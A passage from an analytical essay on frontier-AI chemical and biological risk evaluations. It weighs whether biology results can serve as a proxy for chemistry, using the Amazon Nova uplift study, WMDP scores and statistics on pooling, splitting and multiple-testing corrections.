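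This problem affects the uplift results less. Each domain had its own control group, and a strict panel would mark down both the assisted and the unassisted plans, so the difference between them would stay about the same. The finding that neither domain showed material uplift is therefore more reliable than the finding that the model taught chemistry better.

All the results are also limited because nobody carried out the plans and the team tested only one model, before its release. A different model could be strong in biology and weak in chemistry. Amazon was studying its own product, so it had an interest in reassuring findings, although it published an unwelcome one about radiological weapons.

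### Three ways to combine the results

A developer that wants one verdict needs a rule for combining the domains. Averaging is the most familiar. Weighted by the number of plans, the overall rate of expert-level instruction is

(90 × 69 + 94 × 19 + 78 × 68 + 91 × 26) / 353 ≈ 44 percent.

The overall rate of 44 percent is approximate because the paper describes the unit for this measure sometimes as a plan and sometimes as a conversation. The rate also doesn't represent any of the four domains, since even the nearest, nuclear, is 18 points away. Averaging only chemistry and biology gives about 43 percent, which is no more informative about either domain. The overall rate also depends on how many people the organisers recruit for each domain. Twice as many chemical plans with the same results would have raised it from 44 to 49 percent without any change in the model.

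The alternatives are to call the model above the threshold if any domain exceeds its bar, or to judge it by biology alone. The table applies all three rules to the study's results. It uses an invented bar of 50 percent because every domain exceeded the study's own bar of 10 percent.

| Measure | Average | Any domain over its bar | Biology as the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level instruction, bar of 10% | Above | Above | Above |
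| Expert-level instruction, invented bar of 50% | Below | Above (chemical, radiological) | Below |
| Estimated chance of mass casualties | No common bar | Above (chemical, radiological) | Below |
| Material uplift | No single scale | Above (radiological) | Below |

The choice of rule matters only when some domains are above the threshold and others are below it. Averaging then understates the risk in the domains above it. If only one of four equally weighted domains improved, its gain would have to reach 40 percent of the scale before the average gain reached 10 percent.

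Biology is a falsely reassuring indicator for chemistry in two rows, the one for expert-level instruction with the invented bar and the one for mass casualties. It would also have missed the radiological uplift, though OpenAI does not use biology as an indicator for that. On material uplift, the measure closest to OpenAI's High threshold, biology gave the right answer for chemistry because neither field crossed the threshold for that measure. The study shows that the two fields can give different results on some measures, but not that OpenAI's proxy would have misclassified this model.

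The safest of the three rules is to call a model above the threshold when any domain exceeds its threshold, provided the developer also says which domain it was. Amazon needed to know this to choose its response. It added training data aimed at the radiological weakness, updated its content filter and repeated the test, after which the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. A chemical finding would have called for different data. Yet in a table comparing their study with earlier ones, Gupta and colleagues summarise their result as "Below threshold overall", before adding that radiological was slightly above. Anyone who read only the first half would have seen no reason for the changes Amazon then made.

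### What splitting costs

Assessing each domain separately leaves less data for each verdict. If 353 plans are divided equally among four domains, each domain has about 88. The standard error, which measures how far a result is likely to stray by chance, is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so it doubles when the sample is a quarter as large. For a rate near 50 percent, it rises from about 2.7 percentage points to 5.3.

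That loss has to be weighed against the error from averaging. The pooled rate of 44 percent is precise, but it overestimates the rate for biology by 25 points. With these sample sizes, pooling gives a more accurate estimate for a domain only if the domain's true rate is within about five points of the average. The four domains in the Amazon study were 18 to 25 points away.

Partial pooling is a compromise between pooling the domains and splitting them. It moves each domain's result towards the average, and the more the domains differ, the less it moves them. Here they differ so much that each domain's own result would get about 97 percent of the weight, so the estimates would be almost the same as with splitting.

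Splitting can even make uplift easier to detect. Suppose the model improves plans by an amount g in some of four equally large domains and does nothing in the others, and let s be the standard error within one domain. A separate test of an affected domain has a signal of g/s. If k domains are affected, the average gain is kg/4 and its standard error is s/2, so a pooled test has a signal of

(kg/4) / (s/2) = kg/2s.

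| Domains with uplift (k) | Strength of the pooled test compared with a separate one |
|---|---|
| 1 | Half |
| 2 | Equal |
| 3 | One and a half times |
| 4 | Twice |

Pooling therefore helps when a model is broadly dangerous but hurts when it is dangerous in only one field. Gupta and colleagues confirmed uplift in one of four domains, the case where separate tests work best.

Running separate tests also raises the chance of a false alarm. With four independent tests at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18.5 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Testing each domain at 1.25 percent brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent.

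The correction makes real uplift harder to detect. If a study has an 80 percent chance of finding a given effect in one domain, the correction lowers that chance to about 62 percent. Restoring it to 80 percent would take about 42 percent more participants in each domain. A study of Amazon's size would need more than 200 extra people.

Splitting may add less than this, because most of the comparisons arise within each domain. If experts grade every measure at all five stages of a chemical or biological plan, and add their estimates for the whole plan, evaluators have to correct for 29 measures even if they study a single domain. Going from 29 comparisons to 116, for four domains, would require only about 20 percent more participants. Evaluators could reduce even that by naming a few main measures in advance.

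A developer can also choose which error to risk. After a false alarm in chemistry, it can repeat the chemical test and lift the restrictions if the result doesn't recur. It may discover a missed danger only after someone has misused the model, and it can't take back weights it has already published.

### Whether chemical and biological scores rise together

The proxy would be easier to defend if models that do well in biology reliably did well in chemistry. The WMDP quiz allows a rough check, because developers often publish its biological and chemical scores together. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model called CWM, gives both scores for that model and three others. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* gives both for Nova Premier and states the improvement over the earlier Nova Pro, from which Nova Pro's scores can be calculated.

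| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 76.5% | 9.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 73.3% | 13.0 |
| Nova Premier | 84% | 66% | 18 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 65.9% | 17.3 |
| Nova Pro | 82% | 63% | 19 |
| CWM | 78.1% | 64.6% | 13.5 |

The scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.78 (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). But the sample is only six models, two of them from the same family, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 1.

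Even with a correlation of 0.78, a biology score in this group would predict the chemistry score only to within about 11 points either way, a wider band than the full range of chemistry scores in the table. Llama 4 Maverick is about 3 points ahead of Qwen3-Coder in biology and more than 10 ahead in chemistry. Nova Pro scores higher than CWM in biology and slightly lower in chemistry, though that reversal is within the margin of error and the two developers may have run the test differently. The biology scores are also clustered near the top of the scale, so they don't distinguish these models well.

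Every model in the table scored higher in biology than in chemistry, but the biology questions may simply have been easier, since nobody wrote the two sets to be equally hard. The scores therefore don't show that models cross the biology threshold before the chemistry one, as the proxy requires.

In the Amazon study, experts rated the model's instruction higher in chemistry than in biology, the opposite of the order in the quiz scores. Neither measure is a clean comparison of the two fields, but the disagreement is a reason not to assume that one always ranks above the other.

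Scores on biology and chemistry knowledge tests may also rise together even if the practical help models can give in the two fields does not. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 Sonnet both scored 94.6 percent on a test of cybersecurity knowledge, but 13.3 and 31.7 percent, respectively, on a benchmark of simulated attacks. If a knowledge test can't predict practical performance within one field, a correlation between knowledge tests in two fields is weak evidence about how much a model could help with biological or chemical weapons.

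Properly validating a biological result as a proxy for a chemical one would require biological results for a set of models known to have crossed the chemical threshold. If all of them had also crossed the biological threshold, about 30 models would be enough for 95 percent confidence that the proxy misses fewer than one in ten models that cross the chemical threshold. No developer has published anything close to such a set, and building one would require the chemical tests that the proxy is meant to replace.

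A developer can give biological risks priority without using biological results as a proxy for chemical ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* puts biological threats first because they are cost-effective, easy to conceal, potentially virulent and capable of disrupting society. It still runs chemical tests, for complete coverage, and reports the results separately.
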